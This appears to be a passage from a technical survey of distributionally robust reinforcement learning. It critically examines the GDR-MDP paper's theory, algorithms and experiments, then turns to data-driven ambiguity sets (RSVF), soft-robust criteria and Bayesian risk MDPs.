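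*Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into the group distributionally robust MDP, or GDR-MDP. The agent infers a belief over groups of tasks, and its policy maximises the expected return under the worst belief in an ambiguity set around the inferred one. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car that always assumes other drivers are aggressive, whatever it has just seen them do, and so blocks traffic by waiting until the road is completely clear.

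The GDR-MDP paper names SIRSA as the closest earlier work. It describes SIRSA as optimising CVaR over an uncertainty set centred on a point estimate, whereas GDR-MDP uses an ambiguity set of beliefs and also models groups of tasks. But CVaR is also a worst case over beliefs, so the two methods differ mainly in the centre and shape of the set. SIRSA applies CVaR to a uniform distribution over a box, while GDR-MDP puts a total-variation ball around the inferred belief.

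### Tasks in groups

A latent MDP is a finite list of tasks with a probability for each. The hierarchical latent MDP that Xu and colleagues define adds a layer of groups above the tasks. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a group $z$ from a distribution $w(z)$, then draws a task $c$ from that group's distribution $\mu_z(c)$. Both stay fixed until the episode ends and are hidden from the agent.

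Tasks are grouped because some hidden parameters affect the right behaviour more than others. For the peg-holding arm, one group could contain all the tasks with a thin peg and the other those with a thick peg, with a range of gains in each. The agent keeps a belief $b(z)$ over the groups only. The belief starts uniform, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, using one likelihood for each group. The agent calculates these likelihoods from prior knowledge that may be inaccurate, and GDR-MDP should protect against this error.

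A belief over groups implies a belief over tasks, $b(c) = \sum_z \mu_z(c)\, b(z)$. Xu and colleagues point out that many different groupings lead to the same task probabilities. The grouping is therefore an extra assumption that someone who knows the domain has to supply.

Xu and colleagues treat the current state and $b(z)$ as a sufficient summary of everything the agent has seen, which is not true in general. The arm can measure its gain with one movement, but a belief about pegs cannot record the result. Since the weights $\mu_z(c)$ never change, the model's uncertainty about the gain is the same after forty movements as it was before the first. This does little harm if the tasks in a group require nearly the same behaviour, or if the current state reveals the difference between them.

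### A new adversary at every belief

GDR-MDP's objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat b_0, \dots, \hat b_T \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat b,\; c \sim \mu_z}\Big[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \Big] ,$$

where the adversary replaces the agent's belief at each step $t$ with an altered belief $\hat b_t$. If the ambiguity set $\mathcal{C}$ can link the choices at different steps in any way it likes, finding the best policy is intractable. Xu and colleagues therefore assume belief-wise rectangularity, or b-rectangularity:

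$$\mathcal{C} = \bigotimes_{b} \mathcal{C}_b .$$

Each belief $b$ that the agent might hold has a local set $\mathcal{C}_b$ around it, and the adversary's choice in one set does not restrict its choice in any other.

This assumption is modelled on s-rectangularity, a weaker form of rectangularity in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, many convenient properties of sets that are rectangular in both state and action extend to this broader class. However, a deterministic policy is not always enough for s-rectangular sets. The adversary commits before the agent draws an action, so randomising can help, as it did in RAMCP's bandit.

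With b-rectangularity, the value of holding belief $b$ in state $s$ satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

$$V(b,s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{C}_b} \sum_z \hat b(z) \sum_c \mu_z(c) \sum_a \pi(a) \Big[ r^c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^c(s' \mid s,a)\, V(b',s') \Big].$$

The altered belief $\hat b$ determines the probabilities of the next reward and state. The equation lets the adversary choose a different $\hat b$ in each physical state, which a product over beliefs alone does not quite allow. The agent carries forward $b'$, the ordinary update of its own belief. As printed, $b'$ depends only on the current state, so no action could be worth taking for the information it provides. The pseudocode instead uses the next state, which the action can influence.

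Xu and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most $d$, the quantities in the brackets differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do the best worst cases computed from them. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest error at least halves every 69 updates.

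The solution is for a harsher game than the one the agent plays, because the adversary can favour different groups at different steps. In the two-choice example from the discussion of SIRSA, suppose the contexts are groups, the agent holds a belief of 0.5 in each and gets no informative observations, and the adversary can move up to 0.2 of probability. At each choice, the adversary lowers the probability that the risk pays off to 0.3, so the risk looks worth 3 and the safe option 4. The agent therefore plays safe twice and earns 8, although taking both risks would be worth at least 10 under any single belief about the group.

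### Four values in order

Xu and colleagues compare GDR-MDP with other kinds of robustness using a simpler objective, in which the adversary chooses once per episode. The adversary's budget $\xi$ is the radius of a total-variation ball, and it is the same for groups and tasks.

| Formulation | What the adversary chooses | Value of policy $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| GDR (group distributionally robust) | a belief over groups within $\xi$ of $b(z)$ | $\min_{\hat b} \sum_z \hat b(z) \sum_c \mu_z(c) J(\pi;c)$ |
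| GR (group robust) | any one group | $\min_z \sum_c \mu_z(c) J(\pi;c)$ |
| DR (distributionally robust) | a belief over tasks within $\xi$ of $b(c)$ | $\min_{\hat b} \sum_c \hat b(c) J(\pi;c)$ |
| R (robust) | any one task | $\min_c J(\pi;c)$ |

Theorem 2 states that for every policy

$$V_{GDR}(\pi) \ge V_{GR}(\pi) \ge V_R(\pi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{GDR}(\pi) \ge V_{DR}(\pi) .$$

The first chain holds because an adversary limited to a ball cannot lower the value more than one that can pick any belief, including certainty in the worst group, and because the average over a group is never below the value of its worst task. The second inequality holds if every belief over tasks that the group adversary can produce also lies in the task adversary's ball. The theorem does not rank GR against DR. When $\xi = 0$, DR is the mean and is at least as high as GR, but when $\xi = 1$, it equals R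 and is at most as high as GR.

Theorem 3 extends the order to the best policy under each formulation. The best GDR policy has at least as high a GDR value as the best DR policy, whose GDR value is at least as high as its DR value. The order between GDR and DR also holds when the adversary moves at every step, if both versions update the belief over groups in the same way. One can show this by working backwards from the last step, since a smaller set at each step never lowers the value.

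Xu and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a bandit in which the agent acts once. A risky action earns a reward of 22 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, and a safe action earns 5 in both. Group 1 leads to task 1 with probability 0.8, and group 2 always leads to task 2. The agent believes the two groups are equally likely, so it gives task 1 a probability of 0.4. The radius is 0.2.

| Formulation | Lowest probability of task 1 | Worst value of the risky action | Choice |
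|---|---|---|---|
| GDR | 0.24 | 5.28 | Risky |
| GR | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| DR | 0.20 | 4.40 | Safe |
| R | 0 | 0 | Safe |

The DR adversary subtracts 0.2 directly from the probability of task 1. The GDR adversary lowers the probability of group 1 from 0.5 to 0.3, and only 80% of that reduction, or 0.16, reaches task 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that grouping can lead to a less conservative policy with higher returns.

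### A higher value from a weaker adversary

Here the GDR ball of radius 0.2 is the same as a DR ball of radius 0.16, so choosing a smaller radius would have produced the risky action without groups. A radius of zero would give an even higher value, 8.8, but no protection.

The theorems thus compare guarantees that cover different sets of beliefs. Grouping raises the guaranteed value by excluding some beliefs that the DR ball includes, but it does not change what a policy earns in any task. If task 1 actually has a probability of 0.2, the risky action earns 4.4 on average and the safe one earns 5. The DR policy allows for this case and the GDR policy does not. A higher robust value therefore reflects less pessimism when the adversary has a smaller set of beliefs to choose from, and should not be read as more protection.

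GDR-MDP's lower pessimism is still useful if the beliefs it excludes are impossible. If 80% of group 1's tasks are task 1, the agent can only be wrong about the group, and a DR agent prepares for errors it cannot make. But if the proportions within groups may also be wrong, GDR-MDP ignores that risk. An agent that correctly believes it is in group 1 is not protected if the share of task 1 falls from 80% to 20%, unless the shift towards group 2 that the ball allows happens to protect it.

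Supervised learning has the same problem. Conventional group-robust training protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds a second ambiguity set inside each group, based on the Wasserstein distance. A similar extension of GDR-MDP would restore some of the missing protection but also bring back some of the extra caution that grouping removed.

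### Which total variation?

The inequality $V_{GDR} \ge V_{DR}$ depends on the claim that the group ball maps inside the task ball. With the standard total variation distance, this follows from a general fact called the data-processing inequality: passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the distance between them. If $p$ is an altered belief over groups, then

$$\tfrac12 \sum_c \Big| \sum_z \mu_z(c)\,\big(p(z)-b(z)\big) \Big| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_z |p(z)-b(z)| \sum_c \mu_z(c) \;=\; \tfrac12 \sum_z |p(z)-b(z)| ,$$

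because the weights within each group sum to one.

However, the paper's Definition 4 describes the ball as

$$\Big\{ \nu' : \sup_{X \in \mathcal{X}} |\nu'(X) - \nu(X)| \le \xi \Big\} ,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible outcomes. Standard total variation takes the largest difference over all *events*, meaning all collections of outcomes. Read literally, the printed formula considers only one outcome at a time, so each group's probability can change by $\xi$ whatever happens to the others.

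Under that reading the claim is false. Suppose there are four groups with a belief of 0.25 in each. Groups 1 and 2 always give task 1, and groups 3 and 4 always give task 2. With $\xi = 0.1$, the adversary can lower the belief in groups 1 and 2 to 0.15 each and raise the belief in the other two to 0.35 each. The belief in each group changes by only 0.1, but the probability of task 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a shift of $2\xi$. A policy that earns 10 in task 1 and nothing in task 2 therefore has a GDR value of 3. Its DR value is 4, because the task adversary can lower the probability of task 1 only to 0.4, so the order in Theorem 2 is reversed.

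The proof in Appendix B.2 mixes the two definitions. It introduces both sets with the one-outcome formula, but then bounds the change in each task's probability by the sum of all the increases in group probabilities. That sum is the standard total variation distance, which the one-outcome formula would not keep below $\xi$. The proof ends by showing only that each task's probability changes by at most $\xi$, which is the weaker, one-outcome condition. It therefore establishes that a standard total variation ball of distributions over groups maps into a one-outcome ball of distributions over tasks.

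A short repair is to use standard total variation on both sides, which makes Theorems 2 and 3 correct. The argument for one task also works for any event, because the probability of an event within a group, like that of a single task, lies between 0 and 1. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) left the definition and the proof unchanged in the version they published the following year.

The two definitions agree when there are at most three outcomes, because then either only one probability increases or only one decreases. They can differ greatly when there are more outcomes. For 18 equally likely tasks and $\xi = 0.2$, the adversary can use the one-outcome ball to put all the probability on four tasks, a total variation distance of 0.78 from the uniform belief.

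### Training against nearby beliefs

Xu and colleagues adapt three standard deep-learning algorithms. GDR-DQN is for problems with a short list of actions, and GDR-SAC is for continuous control. Both learn a function $Q(b,s,a)$ that predicts the return from action $a$ when the agent holds belief $b$ in state $s$. Ordinary training moves this prediction towards the reward received plus the predicted value of the next state. The robust versions first replace the next belief with the worst one nearby. Written with the discount and the choice of next action that the printed loss omits, the target for GDR-DQN is

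$$r + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{C}_{b'}} \max_{a'} Q(p, s', a') .$$

Suppose that a lunar lander has two possible engine modes and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. It can descend fast or slowly. These are invented values for the state it reaches next, as a function of the belief it then holds:

| Next state | Belief 0.9 | Belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, after a fast descent | 76 | 28 |
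| High, after a slow descent | 58 | 54 |

Ordinary training favours the fast descent. With a radius of 0.2, the robust targets are 28 for the fast descent and 54 for staying high, so the lander learns to stay high, where confusion about the engine does little harm.

The target differs from the Bellman equation. In the equation, the agent keeps its own belief while the altered belief determines what happens. In the target, the altered belief is an input to $Q$, which then predicts the return of an agent that holds that belief and acts on it. The reward $r$ comes from actual runs, so the adversary does not alter it. The one-step bandit has no next state, so GDR-DQN and its DR counterpart would both learn the plain average and choose the risky action at every radius. The training encourages an agent to avoid situations in which a wrong belief would reduce its return, but it does not make the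 agent act more cautiously once it is in one.

GDR-PPO builds on a policy-gradient method and penalises the return that follows each step by

$$R_{drop} = V(b_t,s_t) - \min_{p \in \mathcal{C}_{b_t}} V(p,s_t) ,$$

the predicted loss of value if the belief is wrong. The intention is to make runs less likely if they pass through fragile states. But this quantity depends only on the state and belief before the agent acts, so every action available at that moment gets the same penalty. In an ordinary policy gradient, it would be a baseline and cancel on average. To steer the agent away from fragile states, the penalty would have to count against the earlier actions that led there. PPO limits the size of each update in a way that depends on the sign of the estimated advantage, so the penalty can still affect training, though in no obviously cautious direction. Unless the code differs from the formula,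 it is unclear why GDR-PPO should be more robust.

### The search for the worst belief

All three algorithms need the worst belief in the ball, and since a neural network is not linear in the belief, there is no simple formula for it. Xu and colleagues adapt the fast gradient sign method, which researchers devised to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier. The search picks one group at random. It changes every other group's probability by a fixed step, in a direction given by the sign of the network's gradient, and then adjusts the chosen group so that the probabilities again sum to one. It repeats this up to 10 times in the football experiment and up to 50 times in the other two. (The printed formula adds the step where a search for a minimum should subtract it, presumably by mistake.)

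Even with the sign corrected, a step can raise the value instead of lowering it, because it doesn't account for the effect of adjusting the chosen group. Suppose the network's prediction near the current belief is $10\,p(1) + 5\,p(2)$, so the worst belief puts as much weight as possible on group 2. If the search happens to choose group 2 for the final adjustment, it lowers $p(1)$ and the value falls. If it chooses group 1, it lowers $p(2)$, the lost probability goes to group 1 and the value rises. On average, the search makes no progress. It works properly when the two gradients have opposite signs.

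The search cannot find a belief worse than the true minimum, so the agent trains against a milder adversary than the radius suggests. The theorems assume exact minima, so they do not cover the result. The order between GDR and DR could even reverse if the search did better on groups than on tasks. With only two groups, as in two of the three experiments, a belief is a single number, so trying a fine grid of values would have found the minimum almost exactly.

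In some related problems, the worst case can be computed exactly. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) optimises a policy with limited memory against the worst model in a set, which corresponds to formulation R. The method uses formal verification to compute the worst model for the current policy, improves the policy on that model, and repeats. It scales to sets of over a hundred thousand models, but it needs explicit models to verify, which the simulators used for GDR-MDP do not provide.

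### Landers, cheetahs and footballers

Xu and colleagues tested each algorithm in one environment. All groups are equally likely, as are the tasks within each group, and no task belongs to more than one group.

| Environment | Algorithm | What defines the group | What varies within it | Groups / tasks | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | GDR-DQN | Side engines normal or swapped | Engine power 3 or 6 | 2 / 4 | 0.4 |
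| HalfCheetah | GDR-SAC | Which of six joints has failed | Torso mass 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 times normal | 6 / 18 | 0.2 |
| Google Research Football | GDR-PPO | Types of attackers and defender | Strength of the players | 2 / 4 | 0.2 |

In the football task, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. When the attackers are midfielders and the defender is a centre back, a good plan is to pass to the wing and then shoot. When the types are swapped, running straight into the penalty area is better.

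The main baselines are DR, G-Belief and G-Exact. DR uses the same robust training as GDR-MDP but perturbs a belief over tasks rather than groups. G-Belief uses the belief over groups without an adversary, and G-Exact always receives the true group during training. Two other baselines are State-R, which perturbs the observed state instead of the belief, and No-Belief, which receives only the state.

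The agents infer the group from a signal that the simulator generates, not from their own movements. The simulator takes the true group, sometimes replaces it with a random one, and turns the result into a likelihood for Bayes' rule. For the tests, Xu and colleagues add a second source of random replacements and call its strength the belief noise level. This lets them control the amount of error precisely, but the errors don't depend on what the agent does, and no action can reveal more about the group than another. A real cheetah would have to try a joint to find out that it has failed, and a wrong model of its body would repeatedly cause errors in the same direction.

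Averaged over five training runs, GDR reached higher returns than DR and State-R in all three environments. State-R failed to learn in any of them. DR became unstable on the lander and the cheetah, and in football it learned but reached lower returns than GDR. On the cheetah, GDR also outperformed G-Exact, which knew the true group. Xu and colleagues suspect that the perturbed beliefs helped training escape a poor solution, in which case the improvement would come from noise rather than robustness.

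They then tested the best policy from each training run at increasing levels of noise. GDR was consistently the most robust on the cheetah and in football. The lander results are less clear because crashes carry a large penalty and the returns vary widely, but GDR beat G-Exact at high noise and DR at low noise. G-Belief was not significantly more robust than G-Exact, although it had trained on noisy beliefs. This comparison is the best evidence that the adversary contributes to robustness. An agent that trains on noisy beliefs can learn how reliable they usually are, but its training does not prepare it for a test in which they become less reliable.

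For football, Xu and colleagues also published recordings of 20 episodes per task, with these success rates:

| | Noise 0.2, all tasks | Noise 0.2, worst task | Noise 0.6, all tasks | Noise 0.6, worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDR | 94% | 85% | 88% | 65% |
| DR | 79% | 55% | 66% | 35% |
| G-Exact | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

With 80 episodes per method, GDR's leads over DR are about three standard errors, if chance within episodes is the only source of variation. G-Exact's poor results are less informative because it trained only on beliefs that were certain and correct, so it had never seen a belief like 0.7. These figures are better evidence that the trained policies work than that the explanation for them is right, since the penalty as printed in GDR-PPO should have no direct effect on the choice of action.

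### Why the ungrouped version crashed

Xu and colleagues also varied the radius on the cheetah. Raising it to 0.2 made GDR more robust, but from 0.25 upwards, training easily became unstable and robustness declined. The lander used a radius of 0.4, so 0.2 is not a general limit.

The paper gives conflicting results for DR on the cheetah. In the main text, training was unstable even at a radius of 0.05, after 300,000 steps of preliminary training with the true group. In the appendix, DR did not crash at 0.01 or 0.05, after only 100,000 such steps. In both, DR tolerates much smaller radii than GDR. At a radius of 0.2, DR crashed even after 900,000 preliminary steps.

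Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory, in which perturbing a belief over tasks does more damage than perturbing a belief over groups, but the theory predicts a much smaller difference. Suppose a policy's return is 10 and 8 in the two tasks of one group and 2 and 0 in those of another. Moving 0.1 of probability from the best task to the worst lowers the expected return by 1, and moving 0.1 from the better group to the worse lowers it by 0.8. DR at a radius of 0.2 should then be about as hard as GDR at 0.25. The gap shrinks as the tasks within a group become more similar, and on the cheetah they differ by only 10% or 20% in torso mass.

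A likelier cause is that DR's adversary evaluates the network at beliefs that never occur in training. DR's belief over 18 tasks always comes from a belief over six groups, so the three tasks in a group always have equal probabilities in the training data. The adversary makes them unequal, and the network's predictions at those beliefs may be far too low. The search for a minimum selects these errors, and the next round of targets then includes them. GDR's adversary stays among beliefs over groups, which are more likely to appear in training. The search may add to the problem, because each step changes 17 of the 18 task probabilities in DR but only five of the six group probabilities in GDR. If DR used the same step size of 0.02, one step could shift up to 0.34 of probability, more than the whole radius.

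Training DR on beliefs with unequal probabilities inside the groups would test this explanation. If DR then became stable, grouping would still be useful, but as a way to keep the network's inputs similar to those it was trained on.

### Confident mistakes

A fixed radius also determines which mistaken beliefs the agent can tolerate. With a radius of 0.2, the peg-holding arm goes to the near box only if it is at least 87% sure that the peg is thin, compared with 67% without an adversary. This helps if the agent is 80% sure and wrong, but not if a bad prior has made it 95% sure, because the worst belief in the ball still gives a thin peg a probability of 0.75, and under that belief the near box is worth 22.5 points. As with any total-variation ball of this radius, the guaranteed value applies to an individual episode only if the agent gives the true group a probability of at least 0.8.

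A larger radius protects against beliefs that are more confidently wrong, but it makes evidence less useful. With a radius above one third, the arm would choose the far box even if it were certain that the peg was thin. The radius does not shrink as observations accumulate, so the agent discounts a belief based on a thousand observations as heavily as one based on two. The Bayesian risk methods described earlier, by contrast, become less cautious as observations accumulate.

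There is also little theory on whether total variation is the right measure of distance. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the choice of set a long-standing problem and suggests training policies with several kinds of set and comparing them in test environments. In its simulations with total variation, Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared sets, all the robust policies beat the non-robust one when the environment changed a lot.

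### The missing comparison with SIRSA

Xu and colleagues describe SIRSA as the closest work to theirs but did not test against it, and no later paper appears to have compared the two methods directly. *Fast and Robust* (2025), a paper on choosing tasks for robust training, presents group-robust and tail-risk objectives side by side. Its group-robust objective minimises the loss on the worst group, as formulation GR does. That objective has no inferred belief or ball around one, so the paper does not show how GDR-MDP would perform against SIRSA.

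The published scores can't replace a direct comparison, even for the cheetah that both papers use. In the GDR-MDP version, one joint fails completely for the whole episode, and the simulator gives noisy hints about which joint it is. SIRSA has to infer a mass, a friction and six failure rates from the cheetah's movements. A fair comparison would give both methods the same observations and let each infer the context from them. Peg insertion would be the most revealing test, since it is the only environment where SIRSA's caution clearly helped. GDR-MDP would need a likelihood model for the peg's size, and its belief would stay uniform until the agent had chosen a box, because moving freely reveals nothing about the size. In the simple version of the task, the far box is already the better choice at a belief of 0.5, even without an adversary.

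## Choosing the size of the set from data

Xu and colleagues fixed GDR-MDP's radii by hand, and SIRSA takes the width of its set from the spread of an ensemble. Neither choice comes with a known probability that the policy's return will be at least the calculated value. Statistical methods instead derive the radius from the data and the probability of failure $\delta$ that the user will accept.

Let $P^*$ be the true transition model, which the agent knows only through recorded transitions, and let $J(\pi;P^*)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under it. The goal is a policy and a computed return $\tilde J(\pi)$ such that

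$$\mathbb{P}\big[\, \tilde J(\pi) \le J(\pi;P^*) \,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, call such a number a safe return estimate. The usual method is to find an uncertainty set (they call it an "ambiguity set") that contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, and compute the worst return over that set. The estimate is safe whenever the set contains the true model. Assuming the lowest possible reward at every step also gives a safe estimate, so the difficulty is finding one that is not far too low.

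The probability in this guarantee can be frequentist or Bayesian. The frequentist version treats the true model as fixed and the dataset as random, so 95% of datasets would lead to a safe estimate. The Bayesian version treats the dataset as fixed and the model as random, so the estimate is safe for a set of models that holds 95% of the posterior probability. This posterior depends on the choice of prior.

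### A radius from counts

Suppose that an agent has taken one action $n$ times in one state and has counted how often each of $S$ next states followed. Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies and $p$ the true probabilities. Their $L_1$ distance, the sum of absolute differences, is twice the total variation distance, so it is twice the largest error in the probability of any event. For a single event, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by $\psi/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$. There are $2^S$ events, but the empty one and the certain one cannot be wrong. Adding up the bounds for the others gives

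$$\mathbb{P}\big[\lVert \hat p - p \rVert_1 \ge \psi\big] \le (2^S-2)\, e^{-n\psi^2/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}$$

is a radius that fails with probability at most $\delta$. The formula that Russel and Petrik use counts all $2^S$ events, which makes little difference. To cover a whole MDP, they also divide $\delta$ by the number of state-action pairs, so that all the bounds hold together.

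Now suppose that there are three next states, that the third is worth 10 and the others nothing, and that the action has led to the third state half the time. The plain estimate of the action's value is 5. With $\delta = 0.05$, the worst case over the ball is as follows:

| Observations | $L_1$ radius | Probability that the adversary can move | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
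| 100 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 3.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 4.85 |

After ten observations, five of which reached the good state, the robust estimate of the action's value is almost zero. Halving the radius takes four times as much data. In a long task with a discount factor of 0.9, a constant shortfall at each step adds up to ten times that shortfall.

The number of observations needed also grows with the number of next states. With 100 next states, a radius of 0.31 requires about 1,500 observations of each action in each state. Russel and Petrik derive a smaller radius for the special case where the agent knows in advance how the states rank by value. Only events of the form "one of the $k$ best states" then matter, so $S$ replaces $2^S$ in the formula. This reduces the 1,500 observations to about 160, but agents rarely know the ranking before they have solved the problem.

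The same formula can set the radius of a ball of beliefs when the belief comes from counts. In the example with three policies, the agent's belief over three contexts was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose these are the frequencies in past episodes whose contexts someone identified afterwards. Ten episodes give a total-variation radius of 0.49, 100 give 0.15 and 1,000 give 0.05. Policy B was best for radii between 0.06 and 0.5, and policy A was best for smaller radii. The agent should therefore choose B after 10 or 100 episodes and A after 1,000, although its belief is the same each time.

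### A set that need not contain the truth

Russel and Petrik illustrate their alternative with an action that has led to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times respectively. With a uniform prior over the transition probabilities, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probability vectors) with means of 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. A credible region, which is a ball around these means that contains 95% of the posterior probability, has an $L_1$ radius of about 0.58, compared with 0.98 for the classical ball. If the third state is again worth 10 and the others nothing, the worst-case expected value rises from 0.11 to about 1.7.

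This is still lower than it needs to be. When the values of the next states are known, only the true probability of the third state matters. Under the posterior, that probability is above 0.245 with 95% certainty, so 2.45 is a safe estimate. A set containing just one model, with the third state's probability at exactly 0.245, produces this estimate. The set contains the true model with probability zero, yet its guarantee is as good as the credible region's.

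For general values $v$ of the next states, let $g(v)$ be the highest number that the true expected value $p \cdot v$ reaches with the required probability. The models that are pessimistic enough for $v$ are

$$\mathcal{K}(v) = \{\, p : p \cdot v \le g(v) \,\} .$$

An uncertainty set gives a safe estimate for $v$ exactly when it contains at least one member of $\mathcal{K}(v)$. If this holds in every state for the planner's final robust value function, that function is a safe estimate for the whole task. A confidence region gives safe estimates for every possible value function at once, which is more than the planner needs, because it uses only one. In the Bayesian version, the data determine that function.

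The remaining difficulty is circular, because the value function depends on the set and the best set depends on the value function. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), works with a growing list $\mathcal{V}$ of candidates:

1. Start the list with a guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest $L_1$ ball that touches $\mathcal{K}(v)$ for every $v$ on the list.
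3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls.
4. If the balls also touch $\mathcal{K}(v)$ for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 chooses the centre and the radius together, by solving the linear program

$$\psi = \min_{p}\ \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}}\ \min_{q \in \mathcal{K}(v)} \lVert q - p \rVert_1 ,$$

where the minimising $p$ becomes the centre. With one value function on the list, the radius is zero. Suppose that a second one makes the first two states worth 10 and the third nothing. The pessimistic models for it are those that give the third state a probability of at least 0.685. The ball must now reach both 0.245 and 0.685, so the centre gives the third state a probability of 0.465 and the radius is 0.44. That is still below the credible region's 0.58, even though the two value functions are exact opposites.

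The loop may never stop, so the implementation switches to credible regions after 100 iterations. The guarantee is also purely Bayesian. Russel and Petrik state that their approach does not provide frequentist guarantees, because the argument relies on treating the true model as random and the computed value function as fixed.

### How much conservatism this removes

Russel and Petrik first tested a single action that leads to one of five states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew the true probabilities from the prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size and computed 95% bounds. RSVF gave the tightest bound, followed by the credible region and then the classical bound. The paper's preprint, also titled *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019), reports how often each bound failed. RSVF's estimate exceeded the true value 5% of the time, as intended, while the other two never failed,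 which means they were lower than they had to be. For instance, if 100 observations are spread evenly over the five states, the plain estimate is 3, the classical bound is 2.28 and the bound from the posterior quantile is about 2.77.

The improvement was less complete in full MDPs. One was RiverSwim, a small standard problem in which the agent has to swim against a current. With an uninformative prior, credible regions were only slightly better than the classical sets, and RSVF was clearly better than both. For a model of an invasive species, in which a manager decides at each step whether to pay for treatment, Russel and Petrik (2018) report in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* that RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as those from credible regions.

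None of the robust bounds failed in any of these full problems, so even RSVF was too cautious. Russel and Petrik attribute this to the rectangular sets, the approximations in building them and the division of $\delta$ among all states and actions. The last is partly avoidable. In the Bayesian version, it would be enough to divide $\delta$ by the number of states, because the guarantee concerns one policy, which takes one action in each state.

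### Percentile and soft-robust criteria

A safe estimate is a lower bound on a quantile of the policy's return under the posterior. The percentile criterion maximises that quantile itself:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y}\ y \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{P}\big[\, J(\pi;P^*) \ge y \,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected, and robust MDPs with data-driven sets approximate it from below. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) object to the criterion itself because it ignores both the average return and how bad things get in the fraction $\delta$ that it leaves out. The second omission is why the quantile at 0.2 favoured policy A in the earlier three-policy example, despite its return of −10 in the third context.

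The soft-robust criterion that they study instead is a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR over the posterior,

$$(1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi;P^*)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(\pi;P^*)\big) ,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. (Lobo and colleagues use the opposite convention for the level, so their 0.95 is $\alpha = 0.05$ here.) At $\alpha = 0.2$, A scores $7.4 - 8.4\lambda$, B scores $6.5 - 2\lambda$ and C scores 4. A is best while $\lambda$ is below 0.14, and B is best above that.

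Like CVaR, this criterion is a worst case over beliefs. The adversary may multiply each model's posterior probability by any factor between $1-\lambda$ and $1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the factor ranges from 0.5 to 3. The good models therefore keep at least half their weight, whereas under CVaR alone the adversary can reduce it to zero.

Lobo and colleagues tested the criterion on a pest-control problem with 51 population levels and five actions. They fitted a growth model to 300 recorded transitions, drew 100 models from the posterior, and set $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. The policy for the average model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A policy based on credible regions was more robust, but it had a lower mean return and did not account for the worst losses. Across a range of settings, the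 soft-robust policies offered better combinations of mean and tail return. This is partly because credible regions and RSVF are designed for the percentile criterion and have no parameter for trading mean return against tail return, so Lobo and colleagues had to approximate one by shrinking the sets.

The soft-robust criterion is also NP-hard to optimise. One of the two proposed algorithms finds the best deterministic policy exactly, but only for small problems. The other scales much better, but it replaces the problem with a rectangular robust MDP, which changes what the adversary can do.

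### A margin that shrinks with the data

The Bayesian risk MDPs described earlier need no radius and become less cautious as data accumulate. Wang and Zhou work out how fast this happens when the risk measure is CVaR. Let $V^\pi$ be the true value function of a policy, $V_\alpha^\pi$ its value in the Bayesian risk MDP, and $N$ the number of recorded transitions. In the notation used here, their theorem states that for large $N$

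$$\sqrt{N}\,(I - \gamma P^\pi)\big(V_\alpha^\pi - V^\pi\big) \ \text{ is approximately normal with mean } -\gamma\, \kappa_\alpha\, \sigma \ \text{ and standard deviation } \gamma\, \sigma , \qquad \kappa_\alpha = \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha} .$$

Here $P^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The vector $\sigma$ has one entry for each state, which is large if the value of the next state varies a lot or if few of the observations come from that state. The factor $\kappa_\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and equals 0 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2.06 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

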